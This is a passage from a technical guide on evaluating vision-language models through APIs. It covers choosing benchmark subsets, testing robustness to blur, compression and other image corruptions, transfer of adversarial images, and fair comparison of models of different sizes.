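| Anchor Points | 6.83 | 6.66 | 6.61 | 5.07 |

The best method in the table, BestRand, is a form of random sampling. The evaluator draws a large random pool of questions and runs a few cheap models, called probes, on all of them. The evaluator then draws many random subsets from the pool, keeps the one where the probes' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool, and tests the expensive models only on that subset.

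The method is designed to avoid the occasional very bad sample of questions. The same questions tend to be easy for different models, so a sample with too many easy questions raises all their scores. Averaging over more models does not remove this shared error. The probes reveal it because their scores on such a sample are also too high.

With 10% of the questions, BestRand's error is about 11% lower than that of random sampling. Random sampling would need slightly over 12% of the questions to match it. The improvement matters most when estimating a single model's score, because an error shared by two models mostly cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other.

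The team could use BestRand at almost no extra expense, because it already plans to run model C on all 1,000 questions and can use those results to choose the 200 that go to A and B. Adding two or three more small open-weight models would make the match more reliable, since the questions that are hard for C may differ from those that are hard for A.

DatBench keeps the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. For each question, the DatologyAI Team computed the correlation between a model getting it right and that model's overall score, across 27 open-weight models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. The correlation is high when only the better models answer correctly, and negative when weaker models answer correctly more often than stronger ones, which may mean that the answer key is wrong.

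The resulting test runs 13 times as fast as the original benchmarks on average, and up to 50 times as fast for some abilities. In document reading, the best 40% of the questions contained about 90% of the total discrimination, which the team define as the sum of these correlations. A random 40% would contain about 40%. This comparison favours DatBench by design, because the team chose questions by the same correlations they then added up. Random subsets also preserved the order of the 27 models well. The team regard this as a weakness of rank correlation, which can easily be high when the models range from very weak to fairly strong.

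A question that all 27 models fail doesn't correlate with anything, so this rule would drop the hardest questions. The team therefore reserve up to 20% of DatBench for such questions, after checking that they are valid. These may be the only informative questions for a model like A. If A and B both answer everything else correctly, at most 40 questions in a 200-question subset can distinguish them. The team recommend DatBench for frequent tests during development and the full cleaned set for final results.

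### When the new model is stronger than the source models

The main objection to these methods is that source models are usually weaker than the model being tested. Bowyer and colleagues measured the effect on the same seven text benchmarks. They took 30 source models from the weaker half of a leaderboard, chose 10% of the questions, and predicted the scores of the strongest 30% of models. The table shows each method's typical error, in points, and the share of model pairs it put in the wrong order.

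| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Wrong pairs, similar | Wrong pairs, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on selected questions | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8% | 24% |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.4 | 4.3 | 10% | 13% |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 11.7 | 13% | 16% |
| Random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 12% | 12% |
| Random sample with correction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 12% | 12% |

The method that did best on similar models had six times the error on stronger ones. Only the corrected random sample did better than plain random sampling, and their confidence intervals overlapped, so the benefit of the correction is uncertain. When the source models came from the weaker 70% instead of the weaker half, the regression's error was still 8.6 points, compared with 3.8 for random sampling.

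The regression fails because it has to extrapolate. Suppose all source models score between 30% and 60%. The regression learns which answers distinguish a 40% model from a 55% one, and when a new model gets nearly all of these questions right, it predicts a score not far above 60%. If the new model's true score is 80%, the prediction is much too low. The corrected random sample avoids this because its regression learns from the new model's own answers.

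This evidence comes from text benchmarks, so the exact numbers may differ for images. Krumdick and colleagues also note that most models on this leaderboard are adaptations of a small set of base models, so they may be less varied than the models a team would compare. But the cause of the failure is not specific to text. Ling and colleagues report that BestRand's errors were 21.8% lower than those of competing methods when the new models differed from the earlier ones in score, family or date. This fits the same pattern, because BestRand takes a plain average over a nearly random sample and so has little to extrapolate.

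Outside teams usually test strong new models. At $2.50 per GPU-hour and the speed assumed for model C, running 30 small open-weight models on the 1,000 clean questions would take about 17 hours and cost $42, plus the work of setting them up. The team can easily afford these source models, but nearly all of them would be much weaker than A. Unless someone has already published results for source models as strong as A, getting them would cost about as much as testing A itself.

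Corrupted images create a similar problem. Questions chosen because they separate models on clean images are often ones that a model only just gets right, so blur is more likely to change its answers. Suppose blur lowers model A's accuracy by 2 points on 700 easy questions and by 20 points on 300 hard ones. The drop on the full set is 7.4 points, but the drop on a subset of only the hard questions would be 20. To measure a drop, the team should use a random sample, or one that keeps the original mix of easy and hard questions.

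### Shortening a benchmark or repairing it

A shortened benchmark should give the same result as the original at a lower cost, whereas a repaired benchmark leaves out bad questions, so its scores should differ. Ling and colleagues treat shortening and repair as separate tasks because a repaired benchmark needs its own evidence that it measures the right thing.

MMGist combines both. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, started with 23,250 questions from 18 image benchmarks and removed more than two thirds of them in three stages:

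1. Five models answered each question eight times without the image. The researchers removed questions on which the average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions. This left 13,785.
2. Twelve models answered the remaining questions with the image, again eight times each. Questions with an average accuracy above 90% were too easy to separate current models, and removing them left 8,831.
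3. Simple rules flagged suspicious questions, such as those that every model failed. Five judge models reviewed them in two rounds, and human experts checked the ones that the judges rejected. The experts confirmed 1,569 as faulty, which left 7,262.

The researchers then ranked 27 models on both sets. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Twenty-one models moved by at most one place, but GPT-5 fell from fifth to eighth and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 18th to 22nd. Only 0.4 points separated the models in fifth to eighth place on the original set, so a small change in scores could account for GPT-5's fall.

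A random sample of 7,262 questions would estimate most scores to within about 1 point. Since the original scores ranged from 39.7% to 77.3%, it would very probably preserve the models' order too, so the high correlation is not evidence that the filtering found the best questions. MMGist is useful because the questions it keeps are better. Average scores fell by 20.3 points, mostly because the filters removed questions that were easy or needed no image, and the gap between the five best and five worst models grew from 26.9 to 32.3 points.

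An MMGist score therefore does not estimate a score on the original benchmarks, so the two are not comparable. The filters also depend on which models the researchers used. A question that is hard for 12 models from 2026 may be easy for the next generation, so the set will need new filtering. The ranking could also be unfair, because the first stage removes questions that five of the ranked models could answer without the image. There is no clear bias here, since two of the five rose, two fell and one kept its place.

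A team that wants to both repair and shorten a benchmark should repair it first. It can remove questions with wrong answer keys and questions that models answer without the image, freeze the remaining set as the new benchmark, and then draw a random sample from it. If the team repairs and shortens the set in one step, it cannot tell whether a different score comes from better questions or from an unlucky sample.

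### Choosing by purpose

Before using questions chosen with source models, the team should test the selection on models it already has results for. It sets aside the strongest source models, chooses questions using the others, and checks how well those questions predict the scores of the models set aside. The team should run the same check on a random sample of questions that costs the same, and use the random sample if the chosen questions do no better.

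**Screening.** A random sample of 100 questions is often enough to decide which of ten candidate models deserve a full test, as long as every model gets the same questions. At A's prices, this costs about $17 per model. If two models differ on 20% of the questions, the margin of error for the gap between them is 8.8 points, so the team should drop only models that trail by clearly more than that. A fixed subset such as DatBench is a good alternative when the candidates are about as strong as the models used to select it.

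To rank models, the team should give them all the same questions so that their answers can be compared question by question. Choosing questions that separate models well can reduce the number needed, but only if some of the models used to choose them were as strong as the candidates. When checking a shortened test, the team should count how often it reverses the order of two close models, because an overall correlation of 0.98 with the full test can hide several such reversals. It should report models as tied if the test cannot separate them.

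**Estimating a score.** The safest choice is a random or stratified sample. The team can use BestRand if cheap probes are available, and apply a correction if it has useful predictions. The average on questions chosen for their difficulty or discrimination is not an estimate of the full score. The team should report the number of questions tested and the margin of error. A full clean pass is cheap, so the team has little reason to estimate the clean score and should save money on the corrupted versions instead.

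Short tests are worst at finding rare failures. If model A fails badly on 10 of the 1,000 questions, a random sample of 200 contains two of them on average and misses all ten about 11% of the time. Anchor Points may do even worse, because it will place these ten questions in large groups of easy ones if the source models had no trouble with them.

The team can test a larger share of the photographs it expects to be difficult. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 photographs contain very small text. The team tests all 50, plus 150 chosen at random from the other 950, so each of the 150 represents about 6.3 photographs. If A fails on ten of the 50 and one of the 150, the estimated failure rate is (10 + 6.3) ÷ 1,000, or 1.6%. More than a third of this estimate comes from a single photograph, so the team should also report the results for the two groups separately.

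## Measuring robustness through an API

An evaluator can measure robustness through an ordinary API by altering the images on their own computer before uploading them. Interpreting the results is harder than collecting them, because a lower score may mean either that the model performs badly on altered images or that the alteration destroyed the information needed to answer. If the score doesn't change, the service may have undone the alteration before passing the image to the model.

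### The procedure

1. Choose changes that occur in the intended use. Receipts photographed with a phone are often tilted, creased or shaken, but rarely covered in snow. The best guide is a batch of real images from users, sorted by defect. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which GPT-4o picked corruptions from a fixed list for each of six fields of use, ten times per field, and the majority choice counted. The picks were stable. They could still be consistently wrong, so someone who knows the field should review them.

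2. Set two or three severities for each change, up to the worst that a user would plausibly upload, and record each as a number, such as a blur radius in pixels.

3. Check that the answer key still holds. In a mirrored photograph the car on the left is on the right, and in a colour negative a white car is black. The team should drop such questions or write new answers.

4. Confirm that people can still answer. Two people who have not seen the clean versions could each answer 20 images for each of ten corruptions at the highest severity, viewing them at the size the model receives. At 20 seconds per answer, this takes each of them a little over an hour. If they get 95% of clean images right but only 60% of the altered ones, the severity is too high for a test of the model.

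5. Send the clean and altered versions of the same items close together in time, with identical wording, option order and settings. Altered files should be saved in a lossless format such as PNG, because saving them as JPEG adds a second corruption. A very noisy PNG of 1792 by 1344 pixels can take up about 7.2 MB, which is just within Anthropic's limit.

6. Compare the answers item by item, and count the changes in both directions.

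### Right to wrong and wrong to right

*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) contains a good example of step 6. The study tested several models on 170 diagrams, clean and under ten kinds of degradation. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and JPEG compression at quality 30, where a lower number means stronger compression, the published counts give this table:

| | Right when compressed | Wrong when compressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
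| Right when clean | 152 | 15 | 167 |
| Wrong when clean | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 153 | 17 | 170 |

The drop is (15 − 1) ÷ 170, or 8.2 percentage points. If compression made no difference, the 16 changed answers should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1 would have a probability of 0.05%. Holm's correction for the ten degradations raises this to 0.5%, so the drop is still statistically significant.

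Under much stronger compression, at quality 10, the model lost nine diagrams and gained two, a net loss of 7 compared with 14 under the milder compression. The loss at quality 10 is not a clear effect after correction. The difference between the two net losses is also within the range of chance, so it is weak evidence that milder compression is worse.

Under heavy blur, three of the same model's answers went from right to wrong and three went from wrong to right, so its accuracy did not change. A second run on the clean diagrams would show whether these six changes are more than the usual variation between runs.

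Grouping related items can also change whether a result is statistically significant. Under heavy blur, Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, got 18 diagrams wrong that it had answered correctly without blur, and got four right that it had missed. The corrected p-value was 0.043. When the analysis used 138 clusters of related diagrams instead, 17 clusters got worse and four improved, and the corrected p-value rose to 0.072, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

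Some studies test only items that the model answered correctly without corruption, so they can't detect wrong answers that become right. The blur test in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* used 100 items that both of its models had answered correctly, and each model lost 3 points. Part of that loss may not be due to blur. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, mild corruptions turned 1.8% of MMBench answers from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right, a net loss of 0.7 points. Testing only the items answered correctly without corruption would have shown a loss of about 2%.

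### Severity at the size the model receives

A blur of 8 pixels is heavy on a small image and almost invisible on a large one that the service then shrinks:

blur at the model ≈ blur in the file × width received ÷ width of the file

Newer Claude models receive a 4,000-pixel-wide photograph shrunk to 2,212 pixels, which reduces a blur radius of 8 pixels to about 4.4. Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel weakens in roughly the same proportion, because shrinking the image averages neighbouring pixels.

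Vankadaru and DuTell measured how much this matters. Their score is the share of answers that match what an unexpected image shows instead of the model's expectation, so it is not ordinary accuracy. The table gives this share, in percent, for clean images and for images blurred with a radius of 8 pixels before or after resizing.

| Model | Size used for resizing | Clean | Blur at full size | Blur after resizing |
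|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 pixels | 73.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| BakLLaVA | 336 pixels | 74.3 | 67.0 | 34.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 224 pixels | 78.7 | 76.9 | 36.5 |
| Llama-3.2 | one tile of 560 pixels | 74.5 | 65.7 | 48.9 |
| Emu3 | area of 512 × 512 pixels | 64.1 | 51.1 | 31.4 |

InstructBLIP appears almost immune to blur in the full-size column only because it receives the smallest images. The formula fits these results well. On LLaVA-1.5, blurring the full-size image by 8 pixels had about the same effect as blurring the resized image by 2 to 3 pixels, as expected from a threefold reduction.

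When the team only partly knows how a service resizes images, the simplest solution is to shrink each photograph to a size that every service should leave unchanged, such as the 1792 by 1344 pixels of its equalised inputs, and then apply the blur. Vankadaru and DuTell did this for three closed models, with images of at most 1,024 pixels on the long side. The strongest blur lowered the share of answers that followed the image from 90.1% to 76.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 92.0% to 84.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 95.1% to 90.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effect was therefore visible through an API, but the drops do not reliably rank the models, because they ran with different reasoning and sampling settings.

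When a question depends on detail that the team's own resizing would remove, the team can send the full-size file and report the severity as a range. For example, if a 4,000-pixel photograph reaches the model at between 1,000 and 2,000 pixels, an 8-pixel blur shrinks to between 2 and 4 pixels. The team can narrow the range by shrinking about 50 of the blurred files to progressively smaller widths before sending them. As long as the score stays the same, the model was probably not using more detail than the smaller file contains.

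A buyer may want to test the whole service instead. Camera shake blurs a photograph before it is uploaded, so the buyer benefits if the service's resizing hides the blur. To include this effect, the team should corrupt the original file, use the default settings, and report the result as the robustness of the service.

### VLM-RobustBench

VLM-RobustBench, by Saxena and colleagues, is the broadest of the recent corruption studies. It has 49 changes, 42 with three severities each and seven that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings.

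| Group | Changes | Example, from low to high severity |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Gaussian, motion, defocus, glass, zoom | Gaussian radius of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 pixels |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, speckle, salt-and-pepper | salt-and-pepper on 1%, 4%, 8% of pixels |
| Weather | fog, frost, snow, rain, spatter | fog at 20%, 60%, 100% opacity |
| Digital | JPEG compression, pixelation | JPEG quality 80, 50, 20 |
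| Geometric | rotation, shear, affine, perspective, elastic | rotation by 5, 15, 30 degrees |
| Occlusion | centre, random, grid | random blocks over 5%, 15%, 25% of the area |
| Colour and tone | ten changes to brightness, contrast, hue and similar | brightness at 70%, 30%, 10% |
| Resolution | downsampling, upsampling, sharpening, posterizing, solarizing | upsampling by a factor of 1.5, 3, 6 |
| Added content | text, watermark, border | watermark in 24, 48, 72-pixel type |
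| On or off | grayscale, colour inversion, equalizing, autocontrast, channel swap, horizontal flip, vertical flip | none |

The main comparison covers nine open-weight models that answer directly with a letter: three from the Qwen3-VL family, three from InternVL3.5, two from Molmo2, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Two Qwen models that reason before answering form a separate comparison. Every model received the same altered images.

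The most harmful changes distort shapes or resample the image. Averaged over the nine models, these were some of the drops on MMBench:

| Change | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Upsampling by a factor of 6 | 30.7 points |
| Elastic distortion, high (bends the image like rubber) | 25.3 points |
| Upsampling by a factor of 3 | 15.7 points |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 points |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 points |
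| Glass blur, low | 8.1 points |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 points |
| Grayscale | 3.2 points |

Severe failures were rare. Of the 1,197 combinations of model and setting on MMBench, 58 lost more than 10 points, and about two thirds of those involved geometric or resampling changes. Upsampling by a factor of 6 was the worst setting for all eleven models. Other weaknesses differed by model family. Strong shot noise, the grain seen in photographs taken in poor light, lowered scores by 12.9 points for Gemma and 5.1 for the Qwen models.

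Saxena and colleagues suggest that these models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They think this is because the models read an image in small patches, and distortion scrambles the patches while darkness or compression leaves their layout intact.

There are three reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, the paper does not explain how upsampling works beyond the scale factor. Enlarging an image alone loses nothing, so the damage must come from a later step. If the software cropped the enlarged image back to its original size, for example, a factor of 6 would leave one thirty-sixth of the picture, and no model could answer most questions. Second, the researchers report no check that people could still answer the questions from the altered images, which matters most for strong elastic distortion. Third, they scored flipped and inverted images with the original answer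 key, which is wrong for some questions about position or colour.

Saxena and colleagues' finding that severity predicts difficulty poorly is only partly convincing. In 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, the drops did not rise steadily from low to high severity. They argue that this cannot be sampling variance, because the models and the corruptions were deterministic. But the drops depend on which questions were in the sample. If a corruption is harmless at all three severities, its three measured drops will fall in a random order, and five of the six possible orders count as violations. Many corruptions on MMMU-Pro were close to harmless. Glass blur is stronger evidence for their finding, since low severity did more damage than high on both benchmarks. For the Qwen models on MMBench, the drops were 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points as severity rose.

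The results on MMMU-Pro are also less precise than they appear. The stated sample is 532 questions, but the 40.7% reported for Qwen3-VL-30B doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 532. It does match 132 out of 324, and the other clean scores also fit a sample of 324.

Reasoning did not make the models more robust to degraded images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% on clean MMMU-Pro questions when it answered directly, and its reasoning version scored 50.0%. When the images were degraded, the direct version's score fell by up to 9.0 points and the reasoning version's by up to 23.1. Most closed models now reason by default, so an evaluator should not assume that reasoning makes up for a degraded image.

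### Where other studies agree and differ

VLM-RobustBench includes no closed models. The studies that do include them use narrower tasks, and robustness seems to depend as much on the task as on the corruption.

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tests eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on scientific figures. It uses a quality score that deducts points for errors. Rotation lowered this score the most, by 19.4 points on average, while low contrast lowered it by 4 to 7 points and noise had almost no effect. This supports the idea that spatial changes are worse than changes of tone. But in VLM-RobustBench, rotation by up to 30 degrees was not among the five worst corruptions for any model on MMBench. Rotation is probably a bigger problem for figures, where the model has to match axis labels and legends to lines and bars, than for recognising an object such as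 a dog.

The effects of blur and compression vary even more. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), which tests how well models perceive typography, Gemini-3-Flash had the highest score on clean images, 66.7%, but lost 17.3 points under blur and 10.2 under JPEG compression. In VLM-RobustBench, the strongest compression lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than 1 point on average. Fonts differ in fine strokes that compression removes, while most MMBench questions do not depend on such detail. In the typography study, models still recognised colours over 90% of the time under severe degradation.

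The same study describes a trade-off between capability and robustness, because Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% in every condition while Gemini's score fell much more. However, the comparison covers only three models, and a model with a lower starting score has less room to fall. Rehman and Shafique also rank two open-weight models as the most robust of their seven, although the clean scores of those two are doubtful.

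Mild compression raised GPT-5.2's score in the typography study from 53.5% to 61.8%. The study proposes that compression may smooth away distracting noise, but the full table of answer changes and a second run on the clean images are needed before anyone relies on the gain. Sui and colleagues found that such gains can consist of unstable changes from wrong to right, and designed their benchmark, Bench-C, to expose them. They kept 849 of 4,000 questions, favouring those on which three small models changed their answers under corruption. This selection makes the test sensitive, but the average drop in score will probably be larger than on ordinary questions.

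Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Response Wide Shut?* that several older open models were fairly robust to common corruptions. The corruptions affected the models' final answers less than their internal representations. An API user sees only the answers, so they may miss damage that would matter on a harder question.

Given these differences, the team cannot look up which corruptions will hurt model A on its own questions. It has to test them.

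### Screening first, then testing on fresh items

Most corruptions do little harm, so it is wasteful to measure all of them precisely. Ten corruptions at three severities on 200 items each take 6,000 calls, or $996 on model A. A two-stage design costs less and gives better estimates for the corruptions that matter:

1. Put 600 of the 1,000 photographs in the screening set and send each under three different settings. This gives 60 replies for each of the 30 settings, for 1,800 calls and $299.
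2. Compare each reply with the clean answer for the same photograph, and pick the five settings with the largest drops.
3. Send the other 400 photographs under those five settings, for 2,000 calls and $332.

The total is $631. If 10% of answers change, the margin of error for each of the five drops is 3.1 points, compared with 4.4 in the single-stage design.

The second stage has to use new photographs because the screen selects the largest measured drops, which tend to be overestimates. Suppose that model A's true drop is 3 points under all 30 settings, and that 15% of its answers change under each. With 60 items, a measured drop is typically off by about 5 points, so the largest of the 30 will average about 13 points. Reporting that figure, or adding the screening items to the final sample, would make an ordinary corruption look severe. On 400 new photographs, the measured drop for the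 same setting would average 3 points.

This also affects the published worst cases in VLM-RobustBench, each of which is the largest of 133 drops on the same items. A 30-point drop is far too large to result from selection. But Molmo2-8B's largest drop on MMMU-Pro was 5.6 points, and selection alone could produce a drop of up to about 3 points, given 324 questions and that model's usual rate of changed answers.

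A small screen can miss a moderate effect. To check for this, the team can add two randomly chosen rejected settings to the second stage for another $133. The team should calculate the average drop over all 30 settings from the screen results, because the average of the five worst would be much too high.

The team can run the full design on model C almost for free and use the results to add settings to the second stage, but it should not use them to remove any, because model families differ in their weaknesses. To compare A and B, it should screen both models, then test both on every setting selected for either one. Testing B only on A's worst settings would make A look less robust than it is.

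### Wording, option order and missing inputs

The same table of changes works for text. The team can reword each question without changing its meaning, or shuffle the answer options, and count the answers that change in each direction. These tests take little work to prepare, but each altered question requires another API call with the image.

It is best to change one thing at a time, which is why Sui and colleagues restrict their conclusions to a fixed wording and option order. A team that suspects two changes reinforce each other can test all four combinations on the same items. Suppose model A scores 85% normally, 83% with shuffled options, 78% with blurred images and 70% with both. The changes lower the score by 2 and 7 points separately but by 15 together, so 6 points come from the combination. The model may be defaulting to a preferred option position when images are blurred.

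Negation changes the meaning of a question, so a negated question needs a new answer key. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* includes questions that ask whether an object in the picture is absent. On one of the paper's two datasets, the small model SmolVLM2-500M wrongly answered "yes" every time, and a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 14% of the time. A model that answers "yes" to everything would get the same result as SmolVLM2, so the test should also include questions whose correct answer is "yes".

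When part of the input is missing, the right reply may be that the question cannot be answered. Evaluators should therefore distinguish between missing details that a reader could infer from the rest of the image and those that a reader could not. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* makes this distinction by blurring selected parts of figures. GPT-5.2 scored 88.9 when the blurred part could still be inferred from context and 81.7 when it could not. The study also altered the figures' captions, which hardly affected GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both scored 91.3.

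Vankadaru and DuTell cropped their unexpected images either to the surprising object or to an equally large area elsewhere. The three closed models kept the answer that matched the full image in 83% to 91% of cases when the crop showed the object, but in only 30% to 51% with the other crop. These figures come from 41 to 58 images per model, and the prompt requested the single most fitting word, which gave the models little opportunity to report missing content. To test whether a model will do this, a team should offer the option in every prompt, including those with complete images, so that it can also detect a model that declines too often.

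The same approach works for other inputs. The team can remove the soundtrack from a video, one page from a document or one of two photographs in a comparison, and count how often the model invents the missing part.

### Deliberately adversarial images

Ordinary corruptions are not aimed at any particular model, but an adversarial image contains a small alteration, often invisible to people, designed to make a model fail. Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) point out in *PDA* that gradients, the most efficient way to find such an alteration, are unavailable when an API returns only text.

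Evaluators therefore often reuse images altered to fool a surrogate, an open-weight model that stands in for the closed one. An image that also fools the closed model proves that the weakness exists. A failed attempt shows very little, because the alteration may exploit a quirk of the surrogate, the service's resizing may have erased it, or a filter may have blocked the image before it reached the model. An attacker with a better surrogate, more queries or stolen weights might still succeed.

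If none of 200 transferred images fools model A, its failure rate is probably below 1.5%, but only for images made the same way against the same surrogate. The attack success rate of transferred images is best read as a lower limit on how often the closed model can be fooled.

Two controls make the result easier to interpret. The evaluator should check that the images still fool the surrogate after the resizing that the service is believed to apply. If they do not, the test is not a meaningful measure of the closed model's robustness. The evaluator should also send the same photographs with random noise as strong as the adversarial change, because some apparent successes may be on questions where random noise alone would change the model's answer.

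Many terms of use restrict this kind of testing, so the team should get permission first and report any adversarial images that work to the company before publishing. If none work, the team should name the surrogate model in its paper and report that images made against that model did not transfer, rather than call the closed model robust. A stronger claim about robustness would require a test by someone with access to the weights, such as the company or an outside evaluator working under an agreement.

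## Comparing models of very different size

Model C has 8 billion parameters. Model A may have a hundred times as many, but only its owner knows the number. Once the team has scored both models on clean and corrupted inputs, it has to decide how to compare them fairly and whether any difference in robustness only reflects a difference in ability.

### What to hold equal

The team can hold several things equal, and each choice answers a different question.

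| Held equal | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and settings | Which model does better under one procedure? | The procedure may suit one model better |
| Best effort for each model | What can each model do at its best? | More tuning means a higher score |
| Money | Which model should a buyer with this budget choose? | Prices change |
| Time | Which model answers best before a deadline? | Speed varies with the load on the server |
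| Computation | Which design makes the best use of its computation? | Owners of closed models rarely disclose it |

When Yuan and colleagues ranked 27 models on MMGist, they gave every model the same instruction to reason step by step, eight attempts per question and a limit of 16,384 output tokens. They chose "medium" for closed models with an adjustable reasoning setting. The same setting does not guarantee the same amount of reasoning, because "medium" can mean 1,000 tokens at one company and 5,000 at another.

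According to *Included benchmarks*, by the research group Epoch AI, the group's capability index uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across reasoning settings and hosts. This favours models that people have tested more often. If a model's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score from five equally good settings will be about 1.2 points above the average. On a 1,000-question benchmark, a team can avoid this bias by choosing each model's setting on 100 questions and scoring it on the other 900.

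If the team holds money equal, model A's price of $0.166 per question pays for five replies from model B, so it could compare one answer from A with the most common of five answers from B. To hold computation equal, it needs the number of parameters that a model uses for each token:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare open-weight models, excluding the image encoder. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so by this formula model C can process 13 tokens with the computation Kimi K3 uses for one.

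The team should use the same prompt and each model's default reasoning setting for its main comparison, and add a comparison by cost.

### Price, speed and product tier say little about size

A closed model's price is a poor guide to its size. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the falling price of a given level of performance to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms, so a cheap model may be a large one that runs on newer chips or that its owner sells at a thin margin. GPT-6.2 Astra costs half as much in a batch as in a normal call, even though it has the same number of parameters in both cases. Speed is no better a guide, since it depends on the hardware and on how many users share it.

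Product tiers describe a model's place in its own company's range, so they cannot be used to compare models from different companies. The table gives the MMGist scores of nine models, averaged over seven abilities.

| Model | Public information about size | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion parameters, 3 billion active | 55.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | small tier | 52.4 |
| GPT-5 | top tier at its release | 51.4 |
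| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 47.3 |
| GPT-5-Mini | small tier | 45.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 42.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38 billion | 39.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | small tier | 30.9 |

The three small-tier models scored more than 20 points apart, and one scored higher than GPT-5. Known parameter counts also predict the scores poorly, since Qwen3.5-4B outscored a model from another family with over nine times as many parameters.

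The top model in this table is a mixture of experts. Part of its network consists of many blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active at a time. Within one generation of InternVL, the version with 30 billion parameters and 3 billion active scored 35.9, between the 8-billion model at 33.8 and the 38-billion model at 39.8. Plots of score against size should give both total and active parameter counts for such models, because a model can look large or small depending on the count.

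### How the measure decides the robustness ranking

Suppose blur lowers accuracy on four-option questions from 90% to 81% for model A and from 60% to 51% for model C. Common measures of robustness rank the two models differently.

| Measure | Model A | Model C | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss | 9 points | 9 points | equal |
| Relative loss | 10% | 15% | A |
| Chance-corrected loss | 14% | 26% | A |
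| Growth in errors | 1.9 times | 1.2 times | C |
| Loss in log-odds | 0.75 | 0.37 | C |

Relative loss is the drop in accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Sui and colleagues report both the absolute change and the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy, which they call relative robustness.

The chance-corrected version treats random guessing as zero. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), a study of corrupted text, uses this formula:

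share retained = (corrupted accuracy − chance) ÷ (clean accuracy − chance)

With four options, chance is 25%. Model A retains 56 ÷ 65, or 86%, and model C retains 26 ÷ 35, or 74%. The study also corrects for models that drift towards one answer when the input gets worse. This correction needs a score for every option, so the study uses plain accuracy for hosted models without log-probabilities.

Growth in errors compares the error rates, which rise from 10% to 19% for A and from 40% to 49% for C. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. They fall from 2.20 to 1.45 for A and from 0.41 to 0.04 for C.

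Each measure fits a different assumption about how blur causes errors. If blur made a random tenth of the photographs unreadable and the models failed on all of those, both would lose 10% of their right answers, and C would fall to 54%, which is higher than its actual score. If blur instead made every question harder by the same amount in log-odds, A's loss of 0.75 would mean that C fell from 60% to about 42%, which is lower than its actual score. These four percentages aren't enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

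Absolute loss is the clearest measure for most users because it counts the additional mistakes. Growth in errors matters when people have to correct each mistake, since the correction work for A's users would nearly double. Whichever measure is used, A is still the better model for blurred photographs, where it leads C by 30 points. The team should choose its main measure before it sees the results, and report the clean and corrupted accuracies so that readers can calculate the other measures.

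Saxena and colleagues use another correction, which divides the drop in score by the number of points a model gains from having the image. If A scored 50% without the images and C scored 40%, blur would have removed 9 of the 40 points that images add for A and 9 of the 20 for C. This correction uses each model's own score without images as its floor, which is more realistic than pure chance. But the result becomes unstable when the gain from images is small. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B got a value of −6.8%, and Saxena and colleagues conclude that corruption improves its performance. If the images add 10 points to its score, −6.8% is an average improvement of only 0.7 points.

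*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) compares closed and open models on text, images and audio. The closed models led by 10.90 points on clean inputs, but the two groups' drops under corruption differed by only 0.76 points for text, 1.29 for images and 0.91 for audio. The paper concludes that the lead in clean accuracy does not carry over proportionally to robustness. This holds for the drops, but the closed models would still be about 10 to 12 points ahead on corrupted images.

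### Effective robustness

A stronger model usually scores higher on altered data simply because it is stronger. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore ask whether a model does better on altered data than its clean accuracy predicts:

effective robustness = accuracy on altered data − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

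In one example, a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% when the data is altered, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. Ranking by accuracy on the altered data puts the second model first, although it lost 14 points and the first lost 5.

To make the prediction, an evaluator tests many ordinary models on both kinds of data, converts the accuracies to log-odds and fits a straight line. Suppose the line for blur is:

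log-odds when blurred = log-odds when clean − 0.5

The line predicts 84.5% for model A, which has a clean accuracy of 90%. A actually scores 81%, so its effective robustness is −3.5 points. For model C, the prediction is 47.6% and the effective robustness is +3.4 points, so C is more robust than A by this measure. But this ranking depends on the line. If the ordinary models instead followed 0.7 × clean log-odds − 0.2, A would be 1.8 points above its prediction and C would be 1.1 points below.

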